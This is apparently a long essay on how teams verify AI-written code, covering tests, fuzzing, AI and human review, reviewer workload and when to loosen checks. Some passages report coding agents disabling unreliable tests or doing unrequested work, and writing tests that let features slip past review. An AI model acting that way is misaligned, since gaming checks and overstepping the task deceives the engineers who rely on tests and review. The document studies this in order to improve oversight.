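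Faulty changes often pass the tests. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) cites a project that wrote stronger tests for SWE-bench Verified. The new tests rejected 19.8% of the previously passing solutions from 30 leading agents. Suppose the original tests reject 30 changes out of 100, all of them faulty, and the stronger tests would reject another 14 of the remaining 70. The original tests would then have caught 30 of 44 faulty changes, or 68%. The real figure may be higher, because some of the stronger tests demand details that the task never mentioned. When Shen and colleagues rechecked 60 solutions labelled as faulty, they judged eight to be correct.

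Spotify added a check after the tests in which an AI model compares the change with the original instructions. The model vetoes about a quarter of the agents' sessions, most often because the agent did something nobody had asked for, such as reorganising code or switching off unreliable tests. After a veto, the agents correct themselves about half the time. Spotify had not yet measured how often the vetoes were right.

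### Writing new tests

Existing tests can't cover new behaviour. To confirm that a new test meets Willison's standard, a reviewer can remove the change and see whether the test fails. A failure shows only that the test depends on the change, and the test may still miss the dangerous case.

Agents write tests readily, but Luu reports that everyone he has talked to who cares about testing finds the agents' default tests poor. Em Chu, a compiler engineer he quotes, describes them as "thorough enough to smuggle a feature through human code review". People who had hardly tested before are often delighted with them, which Luu thinks is reasonable because a little testing is much better than none.

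Tests written by the author of the code can also contain the same misunderstanding as the code. An agent that mistakenly creates a new key for every payment attempt may write a test that requires one, and a correct program would fail that test. A test is safer when it is written from the agreed requirement, preferably by someone else.

### Generating random inputs

In fuzzing, a program generates large numbers of random inputs and checks that some rule always holds, so nobody has to work out the expected answer for each one. Luu argues that running a thousand different tests is more likely to find a bug than running the same test a thousand times.

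For payments, the rule is that an order never produces more than one charge. Suppose a simulated payment company does one of three things at each attempt, with equal probability: it never receives the request, it charges the card but loses the confirmation, or it charges the card and confirms. The agent's faulty program from earlier makes up to three attempts, each with a new key. It charges the customer more than once in 10 of the 27 equally likely cases, or 37% of runs. Ten random runs have a 99% chance of exposing the fault.

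Luu has repeatedly compared fuzzing with asking an AI to look for bugs. On average, fuzzing found a bug sooner, found more bugs and raised fewer false alarms. Agents can also write the fuzzer. SemiAnalysis' *Finding miscompiles for fun not profit* describes a fuzzer whose owner never looked at its code. It found bugs in software that translates programs for graphics chips, and the AI adjusted it after each discovery so it wouldn't keep finding the same bug.

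Fuzzing can miss bugs if it doesn't vary the right things. Luu says that fuzzing programs written by AI often find serious bugs within minutes but miss things that a hastily written human version would cover. If the random events don't include lost confirmations, a million runs won't reveal a double charge caused by one. A team also can't learn from fuzzing that it has built a feature nobody wants.

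### Running the program as a user would

Someone can also start the whole program, buy something and look at the result. This catches failures between parts that work separately, such as a payment that succeeds while the customer's screen shows an error. Willison warns against skipping this step just because an automated test passes, which he has quickly regretted almost every time.

Agents can do some of this work too. Boris Cherny of Anthropic, quoted by Willison (2026), says the company has Claude test its programs from start to finish and runs Claude-powered fuzzing every day. He argues that AI-written code should meet a higher standard than human-written code.

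A trial run often misses rare faults. An engineer with a fast connection can buy ten items and see ten correct charges, because the confirmation arrives every time. To find a fault like the one reported on Square's developer site, the tester has to deliberately cause the bad conditions.

### Review by another AI

AI reviewers read a change, sometimes with the rest of the project, and comment on possible faults. Some can also run the code. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested nine systems on 174 past pull requests, each of which had introduced a known defect. *SWE-PRBench* (Kumar, 2026) instead tested eight models on how many of the problems raised by human reviewers they could find. Shen and colleagues gave Claude models 90 changes to review, all of which had passed the usual tests and 55 of which were faulty.

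| AI reviewer | What it had to find | Share found |
|---|---|---|
| Best systems tested by Pereira and colleagues | One known defect per pull request | about 33% |
| Gemini Code Assist, a commercial product | The same defects | 8.1% |
| Eight models tested by Kumar | Problems that people had raised | 15% to 31% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 at high effort, tested by Shen and colleagues | Faulty changes that pass the usual tests | 55% |

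Opus 5.5 is newer than the models Pereira and colleagues used, and it could run its own tests, which probably explains some of its lead. It wrongly rejected only 2 of the 35 correct changes. The 55% figure may understate how well it did, since the original task arguably didn't require the behaviour that 32 of the "faulty" changes lacked. If a sixth of incoming changes are faulty, as in the Django project these came from, its review would cut the faulty share of accepted changes from 16.7% to 8.8%.

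The effort setting made a large difference. At low effort, Opus found only 33% of the faulty changes, and it approved 18 of the 90 changes without reasoning first. Raising the effort from medium to high helped Opus catch one more faulty change, but it helped the smaller Claude models much more.

A tool can make useful comments and still miss serious problems. In tests by Pereira and colleagues, 78% of Gemini Code Assist's comments were useful, but it missed more than nine in ten of the known defects. They recommend trying a tool on known defects before relying on it.

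Many comments are also wrong or unwanted. *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (Lin, Liang and colleagues, 2026) studied 31,073 comments by CodeRabbit's reviewer and the replies from developers in 239 projects. Developers accepted 36.4%, rejected 56.3% and discussed the other 7.3%. Of the comments about what the code does, rather than how easy it is to maintain, developers rejected 35.8% as invalid.

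Those figures cover only the 9% of CodeRabbit's comments that received a reply. Developers may fix a problem without replying and write back only when they disagree, in which case the true acceptance rate is higher. They may also ignore bad comments, which would make it lower. The data end in September 2025, and the acceptance rate had been rising. The figures don't measure what share of problems CodeRabbit detects, because they leave out the problems it missed.

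False alarms do harm beyond the time spent on each one. Lawson (2026), in *You can just choose how many bugs you want now*, describes feeling exhausted by AI bug reports and suspects that many programmers now ignore them. An agent can fix everything the reviewer finds and then request another review, but he says this tends to add needless complexity. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) reports that more elaborate instructions can make a model more likely to fault correct code. Luu has had better results from asking several agents, including some told to take the opposite view, to reproduce each alleged bug independently.

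It also helps to ask the model about a specific danger. *The Bug That Shipped* describes an experiment with five models on code in which a scheduled job could run twice. When asked whether they had any concerns about their own code, four models never mentioned the problem and one mentioned it 8% of the time. When asked about it directly, all five found it every time. This is one programmer's informal test, but a job that runs twice is similar enough to a double charge that the specific question is worth a few seconds.

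### Why similar reviewers miss the same mistakes

Kerner (2026), in *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders say...*, reports a survey of 377 engineers and managers, sponsored by CodeRabbit. Of the respondents, 47% said their organisations rely on coding agents to review code those same agents wrote. CodeRabbit sells AI reviewers and benefits if this sounds alarming, but there is still good reason to be careful about agents reviewing their own code.

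A second reviewer adds less when both reviewers tend to miss the same mistakes. Suppose each finds 60 of 100 mistakes. If their misses are unrelated, the second finds 24 of the 40 that the first missed, so together they find 84. Now suppose neither can see 30 of the mistakes because they share a mistaken belief about payments. Each still finds 60, but all from the other 70, so the second finds only about nine that the first missed. Together they find about 69.

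*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) measured how many of 150 planted errors AI reviewers found in programs, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6. In one comparison, a fresh session of the same model found 56 errors, and a second session raised the total to 64. Using GPT-5.4 for the second review instead raised it to 85, or 57% of the errors. If the two models' misses were unrelated, the expected figure would be 64%, so the models tended to miss the same errors.

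GPT-5.4 may have helped partly because it was a better reviewer. On the items that allowed a comparison, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82, a difference that could easily be chance. Song matched comments to errors automatically and didn't check the matches by hand.

Having a different model review code can make the code worse if the reviewer is weaker than the model that wrote it. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 116 competition problems to Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. The reviewer could rewrite the solution but not run it.

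| Writer | Correct with no review | After review by Claude | After review by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

When GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude's solutions, it repaired three and broke 13. Reviewing its own work did help. But having Claude write the program alone gave a better result than having it review GPT-5.5's program, and cost about half as much. A team that wants to add a reviewer to make up for a weak model should first consider having a stronger model write the code.

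Models also differ in how well they check their own work. In *Articulate but Wrong* (2026), models updated old code and then judged whether it still behaved as before. They approved 31.7% of the updates that had changed its behaviour. Five models missed almost none of these errors, while five others missed between 20% and 100%. The models that made the most errors weren't necessarily the worst at detecting them, so a team can't infer how well a model checks its own work from how many errors it makes.

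### Review by people

Human reviewers can judge whether a change makes sense for a business or project, drawing on knowledge that nobody wrote down, but they are much less consistent than their formal approval suggests. Cate (2026), in *Attempting to reverse engineer code review*, had AI agents study 4,176 comments by twelve reviewers on one team and turn their recurring concerns into 57 checks. The agents then applied the checks to about 500 recent pull requests and found roughly 700 problems. Reviewers, including some AI ones, had never mentioned 71% of these problems.

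| Kind of problem | Raised by people or AI reviewers | Raised by people |
|---|---|---|
| Matters of judgement, such as how tasks run at the same time | 75% | 43% |
| Style | 32% | 22% |
| Missing tests | 14% | 9% |
| Problems that automatic analysis could find | 10% | 5% |

The median reviewer raised about 20% of the problems in the changes they read, and the best raised 38%. In 65 cases, a reviewer objected to a problem in one change and let the same problem through in another. Cate's figures strongly support leaving mechanical faults to machines. The score for judgement is probably too high, because the agents derived the checks from these reviewers' comments.

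Most of these problems were departures from the team's habits rather than serious bugs. Cate traced 345 of the unmentioned ones and found that a later fix touched the same lines in 20 cases, compared with about 17 expected for similar new code. The misses did little visible harm, though the follow-up was short, at six weeks at most.

We therefore can't use 20% as the human detection rate for serious mistakes, but it does cast doubt on the 60% assumed in the payment example. If a $100 review found only 20% of serious mistakes, the break-even error rate would be 10%, and reviewing the agent's change would no longer pay for itself. A reviewer who knows the payment code and looks specifically for duplicate charges should do considerably better than one who just reads through the change.

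Reviewing experience and familiarity with the project seem to help. *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (2021) summarises research in which defects after release were more likely when reviewers had less of either. Files that later proved defective had also received faster reviews from fewer people. In one study, however, vulnerable files tended to have more reviewers. Perhaps teams assign extra people to code they already consider dangerous.

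Most of the evidence that people miss more in large changes is indirect. *The effects of change decomposition on code review* (2018) cites research in which small changes were easier to review. In the survey Kerner reports, 67% of respondents said pull requests had grown since their teams adopted AI tools, and 58% said they understood the intent of AI-written changes but not every detail. Another 11% mostly checked that the code ran and passed its tests. These figures don't measure how many faults reviewers missed, but people are unlikely to find faults in details they don't understand.

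Large changes can often be made smaller. *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026* (Lamb, 2026) describes a change to DataFusion, an open-source data-processing program, that first altered more than 1,200 lines. After Lamb asked for clearer tests and code, the merged version altered 191 lines, and a reader could see how the program's behaviour had changed.

A favourable AI review may also make people less careful. Suppose an engineer working alone finds 40 of 100 mistakes, and an AI reviewer finds 33. If the engineer checks the rest just as carefully after the AI review, they find 40% of the other 67 mistakes, bringing the total to about 60. If they trust the AI's approval and find only 10% of the rest, the total is about 40, the same as without the AI.

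There is little experimental evidence on how often this happens in code review. The 2023 experiment on AI assistants and security tested people writing code rather than judging an AI's review. Lamb says that maintainers increasingly seem to approve changes only because an agent has approved them, and Visser, in *Does code review still matter?*, admits that he now pays less attention to AI-written code.

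In Kerner's survey, 74% of respondents said a person always or usually verifies what an AI reviewer flags. This catches false alarms, but not mistakes the AI missed. Engineers can help catch those by reading risky changes before they see the AI's review.

### Whether people should read all AI code

Luu's experience at Centaur, a small company that designed processors, is the best argument against requiring code review. He worked there for about ten years and left in 2013. The company had roughly 20 designers and 20 test engineers, and testing was a career with the same standing as design. Nobody reviewed code by default, though a designer could ask for a second opinion on something tricky. By Luu's account, Centaur shipped fewer than one significant user-visible bug a year.

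About 1,000 machines tested the designs continuously. Around 80% of them generated and ran new random tests, while the rest reran old tests that had found bugs. The full collection of old tests took three months to run, so designers ran a ten-minute selection before submitting a change. One or two engineers sorted through new failures. Luu estimates that testing took 55% of the company's effort.

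This is one person's recollection, and we can't tell how many more bugs review would have found. Random testing is also easier on a processor, which has unusually exact rules for what each instruction should do. But Luu says he has since used the method on every kind of software that people told him it wouldn't suit, and that it worked each time. His account is convincing evidence that very reliable products don't need someone to read every change, but it doesn't support a team that stops reading changes and keeps an ordinary set of tests.

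Some companies let AI agents write and test programs with no human review. Willison (2026), in *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software without even looking at the code*, describes one such group at StrongDM, where people write the specifications and choose the test scenarios. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* questions the approach, partly because StrongDM makes security software. Agents that both build and test a program could easily share a blind spot. Luu has not yet managed to keep such a system improving without outside feedback, such as customer complaints.

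Code review does more than find bugs. Brian Houck, writing in the newsletter Engineering Enablement, cites a Microsoft study in which only 14% of review comments concerned defects. He argues that review also spreads knowledge, exposes the reasoning behind a design, and lets junior engineers learn how experienced colleagues think. If machines take over review one low-risk change at a time, a team may eventually discover during an emergency that none of its members understands the program.

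Laycock (2026), in *Maybe We Shouldn't Be Reviewing All This Code*, shares that worry but thinks review comes too late to solve it. She argues that teams should discuss alternatives before anyone builds one, and that a junior learns more by working beside an experienced engineer than by reading comments on a finished change. She would automate every check that can be automated and keep human review for exceptions, such as major design changes, sensitive security code, or anything the team feels unsure about.

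Her proposal depends on teams doing the earlier work. A company that cancels reviews but never makes time for design sessions will lose the teaching and gain nothing. If it does make time, her version seems better for juniors, because they get help before they have spent three days on the wrong solution.

Lamb argues that human review is needed mainly to check the purpose of a change, and less to find bugs. Much of the AI code he sees works as written but fixes the wrong thing, meets a need that no user has, or hides a symptom. In one part of DataFusion, different contributors submitted a series of patches that each handled one new kind of query and introduced further bugs that produced wrong results. The maintainers stopped accepting these patches and began work on a general design. A reviewer who looked at only one patch, or ran only its tests, might reasonably have approved it.

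Lamb acknowledges that people's pull requests often have the same three problems. He also says he knows of no valuable production system that agents have built, reviewed and maintained without substantial human review. Discussing the purpose earlier, as Laycock suggests, could prevent many of these changes, but an open-source maintainer often first hears of a change when a stranger submits it.

Security is the clearest exception to relying on tests. *Refinement Code Review* argues that unread code is mostly fine if a team has good tests, but that a security hole can go unnoticed for years until an attacker finds it. A reasonable policy is to have people read security-sensitive code, important design changes and anything whose purpose is in doubt, whoever wrote it. For other changes, a team can read less once it has shown that its tests catch deliberately planted faults.

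### Which check exposes the double charge

The agent's payment program would pass ordinary tests even though it creates a new key for each attempt. A normal purchase produces one charge. The usual timeout test simulates a payment company that never received the first request, so only the retry produces a charge.

A test that exposes the fault must imitate a company that takes the money before the answer disappears:

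```python
class LostConfirmation:
    def __init__(self):
        self.keys = set()
        self.charges = 0
        self.requests = 0

    def send(self, card, amount, idempotency_key=None):
        self.requests += 1
        if idempotency_key is None or idempotency_key not in self.keys:
            self.keys.add(idempotency_key)
            self.charges += 1
        if self.requests == 1:
            raise Timeout
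        return "paid"
```

This stand-in for the payment company counts a new charge whenever a request has no key or an unfamiliar one. It then loses the first confirmation. The test runs the shop's program against it and passes only if `charges` equals 1. The junior's version, which sends no key, and the agent's version both produce two charges and fail. A version that makes one key from the order number and reuses it produces one charge and passes.

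The stand-in has to handle keys the way the real payment company does. If it treated every request with a key as a repeat, the agent's program would wrongly pass, so the team should still confirm the result once in the company's own test mode.

An AI or human reviewer could also find the fault by asking what happens to the key on the second attempt. But a reviewer may forget to ask next time, while the test will run on every later change to the payment code.

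## What checking costs in time and staff

Rerunning the lost-confirmation test takes almost no time, but a person has to spend time on every change they read. This was manageable when juniors wrote the code, because a senior engineer could read it faster than a junior could write it. An agent produces code faster than anyone can read it. In a survey reported in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026), the median respondent spent 6 to 10 hours a week on review. If each review takes an hour, one such reviewer can just about keep up with the junior in the earlier example, who submits 10 changes a week. The agent's 60 changes would require six to ten reviewers.

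Agents wrote the first draft of more than 40% of GitHub pull requests in September, up from 17% in March, according to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026). They drafted 110 million that month, about six times as many as in March. GitHub's figures don't show how many were useful or how many anyone read, but the number of people able to review them has certainly not grown sixfold.

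### Where the extra code goes

Meta's 51% rise in changes per developer came with a 106% rise in the code per change. If both figures apply to the same work, each developer produced about 3.1 times as much code as before (1.51 × 2.06). Adams and colleagues report that some large groups had thousands of changes waiting for review. Meta is an extreme case, but *What are code reviews even for?* (Houck, 2026) cites an analysis by the software-measurement company DX in which the median pull request grew by 64%.

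The best evidence on what happens to this code comes from *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (2026), by the Harvard economists Chen and Stratton, which uses records from an analytics company that tracks engineers' work. Firms adopted coding agents at different times, so Chen and Stratton could compare the change at each adopting firm with the change over the same months at firms that had not yet adopted them. The comparison works if the firms would have changed in similar ways without the agents. *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (Woodruff, 2026) reports the results of the November version, which covers 720,542 engineers at 655 firms.

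| Measure | Change after a firm adopted agents |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | +44% |
| Pull requests | +35.7% |
| Tasks finished | +13.7% |
| Wait before a reviewer starts | +59.9% |
| Time from first review to approval | +58.5% |
| Comments per change | +38.6% |
| Labour spent on coding | −22.7% |
| Labour spent on review | +43.4% |

The rise in finished tasks is only borderline significant. An earlier version, with data to March 2026, found no significant rise and ruled out a rise above 12%. The newer data run to August, so better agents may explain the difference, though the set of firms also changed.

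Firms now need about 19% more pull requests for each finished task (1.357 / 1.137). Some of the extra pull requests are probably corrections or work that is never used. Review also takes up much more of the engineers' time. If the total hours spent on coding and review stayed the same, the two labour figures imply that review's share rose from about a third to about half.

Waiting times can grow much faster than the workload. In the simplest model of a queue, if a reviewer is busy for a share *u* of the time, each change waits on average *u* / (1 − *u*) times the length of a review. At 80% busy, the average wait is four times the length of a review. An 8% increase in incoming work lengthens the wait by about 60%, to 6.4 times the length of a review. With a 36% increase, work arrives faster than the reviewer can clear it. Real teams are more flexible, and the firms in the study avoided endless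 queues partly by moving people to review.

Woodruff had claimed in an essay that week that most overloaded teams approve changes without reading them properly. He withdrew the claim after reading Chen and Stratton's study, because reviews at these firms had become slower and drawn more comments, and bug reports per developer had not changed significantly. The bug result conflicts with the Faros AI data in *Vibe Coding*, where bugs per developer grew several times faster than output. Chen and Stratton's result deserves more weight because they had a comparison group. But Woodruff points out that firms that pay for analytics are probably more disciplined than most, and that the study has no data on outages.

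Open-source projects seem to have reacted differently. In *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, Awan (2026) followed 669 developers before and after agents appeared in their projects. The developers' reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive. But reviews changed in the same way in projects without agents, so a project's own agents are unlikely to be the direct cause.

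Chen and Stratton also used their model to project software output to 2031. Output rises by 58% and then levels off if review continues at its current pace, but rises by 341% if review speeds up as fast as coding. Five-year projections are very uncertain, but the gap gives executives an obvious reason to demand faster reviews. Woodruff worries that approving more changes automatically would shorten the time to approval just as effectively as better tests and smaller changes would, and that managers would not see the difference for months.

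### Why AI review hasn't relieved reviewers

Newman and colleagues, most of whom work at Microsoft, interviewed 24 developers at a large multinational company and surveyed 2,590 in July and August 2026. Of those who could compare, 56% found it harder to keep up with reviews than before AI-assisted coding, and 22% found it easier. In addition, 47% said the pull requests they reviewed were too large at least half the time, and 35% said that at least half the time they reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted to.

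About 82% of respondents had used AI for review themselves, and 93% had seen an AI reviewer comment on pull requests they were reviewing. Yet those who used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty keeping up, probably because the busiest reviewers had the most reason to try it.

Most respondents (68%) said AI had made their reviewing faster, and only 11% said slower. But if AI cuts a review from 60 minutes to 45 while the number of pull requests doubles, the weekly total still rises by half. The tools also leave work for reviewers. More than half of respondents said that AI comments missed important issues at least half the time, and 89% had checked whether such comments were valid.

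Respondents could also pick the two changes to their team's practices that had helped most. The most popular choices were expecting authors to review their own work before submitting it (27%) and telling reviewers what a submitted change was for and why the author had made certain decisions (26%). Only 11% chose assigning more people or hours to review, although 31% had tried it or seen it tried. These are opinions rather than measured effects, and only 9% of the people invited took part, so people with strong feelings about review may be overrepresented.

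One interviewee used to read code less closely when a colleague had a good record, but now feels that each pull request needs "the exact same scrutiny as if an intern has written the code", because the interviewee can no longer tell how much of the work the colleague did. A team that can't rely on people's records has to spend senior engineers' time on everyone's changes, including those of its most experienced people.

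### How DataFusion changed its rules

Open-source projects have an additional problem, because anyone can send them work. DataFusion, which Lamb helps maintain, had about 300 open pull requests in the summer of 2026 and 500 by mid-October. The number of accounts opening their first pull request each month more than tripled between June and October.

Lamb used to believe that the project owed every contributor a review. Opening a pull request meant learning the program, its programming language and the project's procedures, so it showed that the contributor cared. Now that agents can do this work, a pull request no longer shows that. One account opened 12 pull requests in under three hours, and some accounts had submitted more than 500. Lamb suspects that most came from short instructions to an agent, with little or no human checking. He thinks most of these people meant well, but reviewing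 their work took him far more effort than they had spent producing it. He found this so demoralising that he began to question the future of open-source software.

The maintainers therefore decided to match their effort to the author's, and made four changes:

- Contributors without permission to edit the shared code can have only three pull requests open at a time, not counting drafts. They have to choose which ones matter most to them.
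- The project turns away agents working without meaningful human oversight. Its policy tells agents this directly.
- A script identifies very prolific authors who are probably making little effort. Maintainers close their pull requests much sooner if they ignore comments or reply with unedited AI text.
- Automated tests run on the contributor's own GitHub allowance. The project had been sharing its capacity with everyone, and on some days tests took more than seven hours to start. They now finish in minutes.

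Lamb also asks for changes far more often, even on pull requests that another maintainer has approved. In one case, he asked an author to read the AI-written comments in the code and explain them in their own words. After a few rounds, the change had shrunk from 1,526 added lines to 1,164.

The new rules solved the testing delay, but the number of open pull requests is still rising, and Lamb doesn't expect that to stop. A limit of three per person can't do much when the number of new contributors triples. The rules may also do harm that is hard to see. A genuine beginner who uses an agent and replies slowly can look just like someone who doesn't care, and the project may lose a future maintainer by closing that person's pull requests.

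Other projects are taking similar steps. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that found AI policies in 118 of GitHub's 1,000 most popular projects. Of these policies, 78% allow AI-assisted contributions, but 74% require a person to be involved.

### What makes an AI change cheap to review

Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 software practitioners in 31 countries about how they decide whether an AI pull request is worth their time. They distinguish between whether a change is correct and whether it is reviewable. Reviewing a correct change can be slow if nobody explains its purpose, and even an unfinished change can be quick to review if its author says clearly what is missing.

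Respondents wanted AI changes to be limited in scope, to have a reason connected to the project's needs, and to come with evidence beyond the usual automated tests. They also wanted a person who would answer questions and maintain the code after it was merged. When any of these is missing, the reviewer has to supply it by working out the purpose, running the program or looking for someone to take responsibility. For the payment change, a pull request that takes little effort to check would alter only the retry code, mention the risk of a lost confirmation, and link to a test-mode record showing one charge.

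The survey also asked how willing people were to accept a change that had passed its automated tests without asking for further explanation.

| Kind of change | Willing if a person wrote it | Willing if AI wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaning up code | 86.2% | 73.6% |
| Updating documentation | 85.4% | 66.9% |
| Adding tests | 79.5% | 61.5% |
| Reorganising code without changing what it does | 52.3% | 19.7% |
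| Making code faster | 23.0% | 12.1% |

The biggest drop is for reorganised code, where the reviewer has to trust a claim that nothing else has changed. This caution seems reasonable, because 14 of the 30 AI performance fixes that Qi and colleagues reran had changed the program's behaviour in untested cases. The effect of AI authorship is probably smaller than the table suggests, because the question about AI always came second and mentioned human explanation.

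About a quarter of those who described how their communication had changed said it stayed much the same, or even improved, when a trusted person took responsibility for the AI's work. Teams also try to teach juniors all of the desired qualities. An agent can supply some of them, such as a small scope, if its instructions require it, but a person has to take responsibility for the work.

### Whether AI still saves time

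For a while, the best-known evidence on whether AI saves developers time was a randomised trial that METR ran from February to June 2025. Sixteen experienced developers worked on open-source projects they knew well, and their tasks took 19% longer when they could use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The tools have improved enormously since then, so this result is out of date.

METR began repeating the study in August 2025. For the ten developers who returned, tasks took 18% less time with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 38% less to 9% more. For the 47 new developers, tasks took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. In February 2026, METR said the data were unreliable. Developers held back the tasks that suited AI best, and more of them than before refused to take part at all because they didn't want to work without it. A pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour probably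 put off others. One participant finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. People who worked on something else while an agent was running also found it hard to say how long a task had taken.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated a 6% speedup across the whole repeat experiment and 12% on the tasks developers had expected AI to help with most. The analysis couldn't account for tasks nobody submitted, so the real speedup was probably larger. METR is considering other designs, such as giving everyone the same fixed task or running shorter, more intensive experiments.

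*One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) summarises an older trial that found larger gains. Across 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company, AI assistants raised productivity by 26% on average. The gains were mostly among juniors, and senior developers who knew their code well gained little or nothing.

There appears to be no comparable trial of late-2026 agents, so newer estimates rely on weaker methods. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, started from Anthropic's report that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. He concluded that coding agents had more than doubled each researcher's output, though some of his colleagues disagree with him. His estimate assumes that a line of code is worth as much as before, which is doubtful because in Chen and Stratton's data, 44% more code produced only 13.7% more finished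 tasks.

Self-reports can also miss some of the time spent checking. In a survey described in *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026), 18% of respondents mentioned the effort of verifying an agent's output, which sometimes exceeded the time saved. The question about hours saved covered only each respondent's own tools, so if an engineer saved three hours but gave a colleague four extra hours of reading, the result would still count as three hours saved.

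Whether an agent saves time depends heavily on how often its attempts fail. Suppose a change takes an engineer four hours to write by hand and a colleague one hour to review. With an agent, the engineer spends 90 minutes giving instructions and checking the result, and the colleague's review takes 1.6 hours. A successful attempt therefore takes 3.1 hours instead of 5. If the attempt fails, the engineer still has to write the change by hand, which brings the total to 6.5 hours. The agent saves time on average only if it succeeds on more than 44% of attempts (1.5 / 3.4). OpenAI's rate for unaided success on tasks of two to four hours was 46%, barely above that. Most teams should do better than this calculation suggests, because a failed attempt is often partly usable and engineers learn which tasks to keep for themselves.

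Chen and Stratton's figure for finished tasks is probably the best overall estimate, because a task counts only once its code is in use, which happens after review. In an earlier version of the paper, they found no sign that firms had significantly changed their staffing or that tasks had become longer. So agents probably still save time after checking, but by roughly a seventh at a typical firm, far less than you would expect from the growth in code.

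### What supervising a junior costs

Nobody appears to have measured how many hours a week a senior engineer spends supervising a junior. The nearest figures are for time spent reviewing everyone's work. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (2026) puts review at 10% to 15% of developers' time, or four to six hours of a 40-hour week. Houck reports that developers would ideally spend about 7%, or less than three hours. Juniors also need help that never appears in a pull request, such as having someone explain how the system works or spend an hour with them on a confusing bug.

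A junior therefore probably takes more of a senior's time per change than an agent does, but some of that time goes into training the junior. Suppose a junior needs 12 hours of a senior's time each week at first, and this falls steadily to 2 hours over 100 working weeks, for a total of 700 hours. At the end, the team has someone who needs little help and can review other people's changes. If a senior spends the same 700 hours reviewing an agent's work, the team gets more finished changes but no new reviewer.

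New reviewers are valuable because they are hard to hire. In Chen and Stratton's data, people who already knew the code did 82.8% of reviews. An experienced engineer from outside would need months to learn a large system, while a junior who has worked on it for two years already knows part of it. A company that stops training juniors because agents are cheaper may save money immediately but run short of reviewers a few years later.

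A junior engineer may leave after a year, and the company then loses most of the benefit of the time spent teaching them. AI agents improve without any teaching from the team whenever their developer releases a better model.

Juniors' own use of AI may be a bigger threat to the investment. If the 26% gain in the older trial means 26% more changes, a junior who made ten changes a week would make nearly thirteen, and a senior would have to read the extra ones. The junior may also learn less from each review. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 62% said their exchanges with authors felt less like mentoring than before, and 19% disagreed. One interviewee felt like "just a pass through back to these LLMs", because authors handed review comments straight to an agent. Some practitioners in Rahman and colleagues' survey have stopped writing long explanations on changes that look like unedited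 AI output.

If a senior engineer writes three paragraphs about idempotency keys and the junior pastes them into a chatbot and submits the output, the senior's effort is wasted. It would be better to ask the junior in person what happens to the key on the second attempt, which takes a few minutes and requires the junior to understand the code.

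## Changing the amount of checking as experience builds up

A manager normally checks a junior engineer's work less closely after a year of good results. This is reasonable because the same person will do the next task and has learned from the earlier ones. With an AI agent, the team has to create that continuity itself, and can lose it as soon as the developer releases a new model.

### What an agent keeps between tasks

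Using a model doesn't change it, so when a session ends, the agent loses whatever the reviewer explained unless a person or the agent has written it down. The harness can load that text at the start of the next session, either as instructions the team maintains or as notes the agent saved earlier.

Suppose the shop discovers its double charges and adds an instruction that every retry of a payment must reuse the order's key. Every agent session on the team then starts with that rule, whereas a junior's lesson helps only the junior until they pass it on. But the rule covers only payments. A junior who has had to apologise to customers for charging them twice will probably also be careful about retrying a refund. The agent may make the same connection, but it is safer to write a general rule that anything the program repeats after a timeout must take effect only once.

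Written notes also go out of date. Amazon says one outage of its shopping site in March 2026 involved an engineer who followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. A colleague who knew the system might have recognised that the page was old. Someone therefore has to be responsible for the agent's instructions and notes, and delete whatever is no longer true.

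### Why a new model makes the old record unreliable

An old record can make a new model look worse than it is. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that between August and December 2025, the success rate of its agent Claude Code doubled on the hardest tasks Anthropic staff gave it, and the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. A team still relying on its August records in December would have checked too much. Some of the improvement may have come from staff learning to use the agent better, and that part would not carry over to a team of beginners.

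The record can also make a new model look better than it is. In Anthropic's test with missing ages, Claude Opus 4.8 corrected the error, but the newer Mythos 5 left it in. A better average can hide this kind of decline. Suppose an agent makes 50 ordinary changes a week, where a mistake costs $500, and 10 payment changes, where a mistake costs $5,000. A new model cuts the error rate on ordinary changes from 10% to 5% but raises it on payment changes from 2% to 6%. Mistakes fall from 5.2 a week to 3.1, but the weekly loss rises from $3,500 to $4,250.

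### A procedure for loosening checks

The same steps work for a junior and an agent, though the agent will have to repeat them more often.

1. Record every task by type, including the ones that failed. For an agent, add the version of the model, the harness and the instructions. Note which checks the work had and any serious mistake that turned up, then or later.
2. Review every change of a given type until enough of them in a row have had no serious mistake.
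3. Loosen the checks for that type only. Go from reading every change to reading a random sample, and keep the automated tests.
4. After a serious mistake, go back to reading every change of that type. Look again at recent changes that nobody read, because an agent may have made the same mistake in several of them.
5. Before switching to a new model, have it repeat some old tasks whose correct results the team knows. Then start the count again, at least for work where a mistake would do real harm.

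Together, the 3/*n* rule and the break-even rule require about 3*L*/*c* reviews in a row that find nothing serious before checking is reduced, where *L* is the loss from a missed mistake and *c* is the cost of a review. If a faulty renaming costs $1,000 and reviewing one costs $50, 60 reviews are needed, which takes four weeks for an agent that makes 15 such changes a week. The payment changes need 150 reviews, as before.

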